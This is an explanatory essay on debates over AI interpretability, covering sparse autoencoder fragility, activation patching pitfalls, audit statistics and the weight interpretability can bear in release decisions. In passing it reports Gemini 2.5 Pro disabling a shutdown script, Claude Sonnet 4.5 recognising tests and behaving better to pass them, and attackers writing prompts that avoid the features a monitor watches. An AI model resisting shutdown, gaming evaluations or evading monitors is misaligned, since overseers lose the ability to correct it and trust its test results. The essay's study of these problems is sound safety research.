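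If they are right, a readable substitute should always have some error, however large it is, and larger models should need longer explanations. The evidence so far fits both predictions. The formula fitted to GPT-4's dictionaries has an error floor that extra latents can't lower, and inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. But these results concern particular kinds of description, and a better kind could be shorter.

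Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to earlier interpretability findings that failed later tests. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. In 2021, another team saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but didn't find it when they switched datasets.

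The comparison of sizes is the weak point of their argument. Many of those terabytes may store facts about the world, which a safety researcher doesn't need to explain, just as a person can understand how a library is organised without reading the books. However, a commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points out that asking a narrower question doesn't remove the difficulty, because being certain of an answer about one part of a model also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. So the complexity argument is much stronger against guarantees than against partial explanations. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do some things in ways nobody can describe simply, yet their bracket-counting circuit was simple enough to predict the full model's mistakes.

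Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. This approach is fragile too. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, the directions researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the ones used to derive them.

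### Features of the text or features of the model

The networks may instead be orderly and the dictionaries flawed. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) point out that activations depend on both the network and the text it processes. A method that studies only activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, can therefore find patterns that come from the text and that the network never uses. They call these "features of the activations", as opposed to the "features of the model" that later layers rely on.

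In one example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four latents could have one each for blue, red, square and circle, which would match the network but make two latents active for every object. It could instead have one for each kind of object, so that only one is active at a time. Training favours sparsity, so it produces the second dictionary, which doesn't match the network. This dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the mistake can't be detected from them.

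Another example is an MLP layer whose ten neurons together approximate x². The next step uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, but an SAE trained on the neurons' values has no information about which one. The right direction would be easy to spot if the layer computed only this function. Chughtai and Bushnaq then imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons per function, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. Many of the directions an SAE found would seem meaningful because they would be active on the right subjects, even if the network didn't use them.

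Two of this account's predictions have held. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that an SAE's latents depend heavily on its training data, and SAEs trained on random networks have produced latents with convincing descriptions. The evidence is mixed on a third prediction, that methods which use a network's weights or later layers should do better. Bushnaq later helped develop adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which uses about the same number of components however many are available. But when Cao and colleagues tried it on single matrices from Gemma and Qwen, its components were barely more readable than chance.

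One commenter objects that weights alone can't show whether a model is safe. The same weights could separate A from B in a harmless application and in a dangerous one, and you need the data to know what A and B are. This is a fair point, and it means that even a perfect decomposition would need labels based on examples, which researchers sometimes get wrong. But it doesn't justify using activations alone. Chughtai and Bushnaq allow for combining weights with activations, and VPD needs text to determine which components matter.

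### Substitutes as the source of the trouble

Cammarata thinks the field created much of the difficulty itself. Researchers believed neurons were hopelessly tangled, so instead of continuing to experiment on the network's own neurons and circuits, they listed features they expected to find and designed increasingly sophisticated objectives to extract them, usually ignoring the original network. Reconstruction error and dependence on the random seed are properties of the dictionary, a second model trained to extract features, so neither problem arises if nobody trains one. Cammarata had long been pessimistic about detailed understanding, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), so his essay is the clearest change of position in this debate during 2026.

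If he is right, neurons should stay readable as models grow. The neuron studies of November 2026 mostly support this for individual neurons. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

But researchers also found fragility in networks they had neither altered nor replaced. In GPT-2 small, other heads took over when researchers removed the name movers, and the circuit's faithfulness score depended on the ablation method. Tiny logical networks contained several circuits that computed the same function. Readable neurons don't solve any of these problems. Cammarata's defenders could reply that better units will eventually give better circuits, and the small neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement supports this. But so far, groups of neurons have explained even one layer's contribution on only about a tenth of prompts. His account explains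 unstable dictionaries much better than it explains unstable circuits.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

The cause of the fragility matters less if nobody needs a complete explanation. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it made significant tactical errors by measuring progress through reconstruction error and sparsity. It improved those scores but couldn't tell what the improvement meant, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for any particular purpose.

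The team learned more from concrete tasks, such as comparing SAEs with linear probes. SAEs were useful for discovery, for example in finding representations of whether a model knows facts about a person. But the team didn't think this justified how much the field was investing in them.

Its new strategy is to choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, find a measurable version of it in current models, and try the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

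The main example from Nanda's team does use activations, and comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the 8% if the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, a possibility Nanda's team mentions but considers unlikely.

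This strategy rests on the expectation that simple tools will usually match elaborate ones and that partial understanding will often be enough. The comparisons between SAEs and linear probes support this expectation. Barez and colleagues add that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave automated auditors no clear benefit in one study. But natural language autoencoders helped these auditors in Anthropic's tests, so some complex tools may be worth the extra effort.

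A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that this way of judging methods will gradually drive out work aimed at understanding. Interpretability has overhead that methods treating the model as a black box avoid, so only the work that wins on the metric survives. Nanda's team replies that a task can measure understanding directly. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and another can try to discover it. The team also accepts that any such task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such statements but miss strategic deception.

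The comments on Leo Gao's essay raise a more serious worry. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, they create pressure for models that no longer show the signal. Using the signal only to choose between finished models creates less pressure than training against it directly, but it still creates some. A simple method that works well today could therefore stop working because developers used it in these ways.

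### The case for full understanding

In a December 2025 essay, Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal Nanda's team had given up. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and reveals wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

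He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a reason to continue, because demanding tests let researchers measure whether their methods are improving. The 26 heads of the "Mary and John" circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, whereas he says about half a dozen channels and neurons in sparse models are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He expects scores on strict tests to keep rising, and thinks researchers could build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018. But he concedes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much less readable than those in the published circuits.

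Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about timing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bets that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic aims for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His optimism rests largely on recent progress with features and circuits, including the discovery of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That count is generous, since about two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead. He also worries that AI will advance too quickly for interpretability to be ready.

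The strongest objection to full understanding is that a person can't hold all of a large model's detail in mind, however good the tools are. Supporters reply that AI could do much of the work, and in 2026 automated agents made it practical to describe large numbers of neurons. But if only another AI system understands the model, people have to trust that system's account, which is a version of the original problem. Automation also hasn't shown how close Anthropic is to its target, because audits of commercial models can't measure how much they missed.

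### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Whichever explanation is right, developers have to decide what to do with the fragile methods they have now. This is easier if they separate detection (finding a problem) from certification (showing that no problem of a certain kind exists). Detection needs only one confirmed case. If researchers show that a model recognises tests and behaves better because of it, that finding is still valid even if their method missed other problems.

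Certifying a model as safe requires covering every relevant mechanism and every relevant input. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could exist in the other 70%. Real cases are worse because there is no agreed way to measure what share of the computations a team has examined. In another of their examples, a team checks only the 1,000 SAE latents that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, and so misses harmless-looking ones that contribute to deception.

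Coverage of inputs is easier to quantify. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% once p is above about 3/n. Developers therefore need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even then, the result applies only to inputs like the ones they tested, which may not include an attacker's.

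### A substitute that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose a model receives a million requests and responds harmfully to 100 of them. Its developers study a readable substitute that behaves like the original on 99.9% of requests, so the two differ on 1,000. If these differences were spread at random, the substitute would be expected to miss only 0.1 of the 100 harmful responses. But the 1,000 could include all 100, and the substitute would then show no harmful behaviour and still match the original on 99.9% of requests.

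More generally, let h be the fraction of requests that lead to harm and e the fraction on which the substitute is wrong. The share of harmful responses that the substitute reproduces is at least

1 − e/h.

If the substitute differs from the original on 0.1% of requests (e) and the cases in question make up 1% of requests (h), it must reproduce at least 90% of those cases. If they make up only 0.01% of requests, as in the example, the formula 1 − e/h gives −9, so it guarantees no minimum. To guarantee 90% there, the substitute would have to match the original on 99.999% of requests.

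Errors may well concentrate on the requests that matter. Training minimises average error, so rare inputs have little influence on a substitute, and dictionaries tend to lack latents for rare concepts. Unusual text caused the altered GPT-2 XL's worst failures, and probably also kept researchers from tracing why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request for malware. Attackers make this worse by searching for failures. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers publish which features a monitor watches, attackers could write prompts that don't activate them.

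### What tests on the original model can settle

A finding from an imperfect substitute can still be sound if researchers confirm it on the original model. This is why the Texas and California experiment on Haiku is convincing, although the transcoder behind it had a reconstruction error of over 20%. Such tests rule out false findings, but they can't reveal problems the substitute failed to show, because researchers don't know to test for them.

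The tests can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) shows that patching can change a model's behaviour in the intended way without revealing how the model normally works. Suppose a toy network's activation consists of two numbers, (a, d). The number a is 1 for the first kind of prompt and −1 for the second, but no later part of the network reads it. The output equals d, which is 0 on both kinds of prompt. A researcher runs the network on the second kind of prompt, where the activation is (−1, 0), and patches in the value from the first kind along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The activation becomes (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

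The patch takes information the network ignores and feeds it into a route that is normally inactive, which makes the diagonal direction seem to carry the information that determines the output. Patching a and d separately would expose the error, because neither patch changes the output. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, researchers may not know which separate patches to try. Barez and colleagues describe another complication in mixture-of-experts models, where a patch in one layer may change which experts later layers use. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the change in experts.

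Even a series of sound tests can't show that an explanation is complete. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever mechanism A or mechanism B is active, and only A is active on the prompts a team studies. Removing A always stops the misbehaviour on those prompts, so the team's explanation passes every test, but the model will still misbehave on prompts that activate B.

Research on small networks that learned group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes modular addition, followed a similar course. Barez and colleagues recount that one team published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023, a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third later found both incomplete. Careful researchers gave incomplete explanations even of small networks doing well-understood mathematics, and a frontier model has far more places where they could miss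 a mechanism.

Better substitutes could narrow the gap. Barez and colleagues discuss a proposal to train the substitute so that swapping internal values between runs has the same effect in it as in the original model. They also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much two models' internal computations can differ for a given reconstruction error. Without such a limit, researchers who find no deception circuit in a substitute can't conclude that the original model has none.

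### How much weight interpretability can bear in a release decision

Barez and colleagues regard interpretability as one layer of defence among several, not a guarantee of safety. They also say that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They want developers to report exactly what they examined, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores, not that none exists. They want behavioural tests and adversarial evaluation alongside any such result, and continued checks after release, because interpretability tools can fail without raising an error, as when a steering vector stops working.

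For audits before release, the survey recommends behavioural evaluation, probes and automated auditing by language models. It lists SAEs and circuit discovery as promising for monitoring a model in use, but not for these audits, where the priority is recall (the share of existing problems that an audit finds). Except in special cases such as high-stakes uses, Barez and colleagues would let developers release a model that meets rigorous practical thresholds, without waiting for full transparency.

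Amodei expects interpretability "brain scans" to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, one of the stricter tiers in the company's safety policy. But he opposes mandating such scans by law at this stage, because the practice is so new that it isn't clear what a law should require. He wants governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release.

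Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want, in remarks quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises a more modest hope that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help if developers combine it with other techniques. A monitor that did this would detect about 81% of the concepts in use. If a harmful plan involved three concepts and the monitor missed each one independently, it would miss all three only 0.7% of the time. If the misses had a common cause, such as an unfamiliar kind of plan, it could miss all three up to 19% of the time.

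The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of interpretability affecting the evidence for a release. It showed that a perfect score on the alignment tests couldn't be taken at face value. It didn't establish how often the model actually misbehaves, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

A clean audit can also count for something if developers know how often the audit catches problems. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and their audit catches half of such aims and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to

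(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If the audit caught 90% of such aims, the chance would fall to about 2%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting aims and counting how many the audit finds, but the true reduction would be smaller if accidental aims are harder to find than planted ones.
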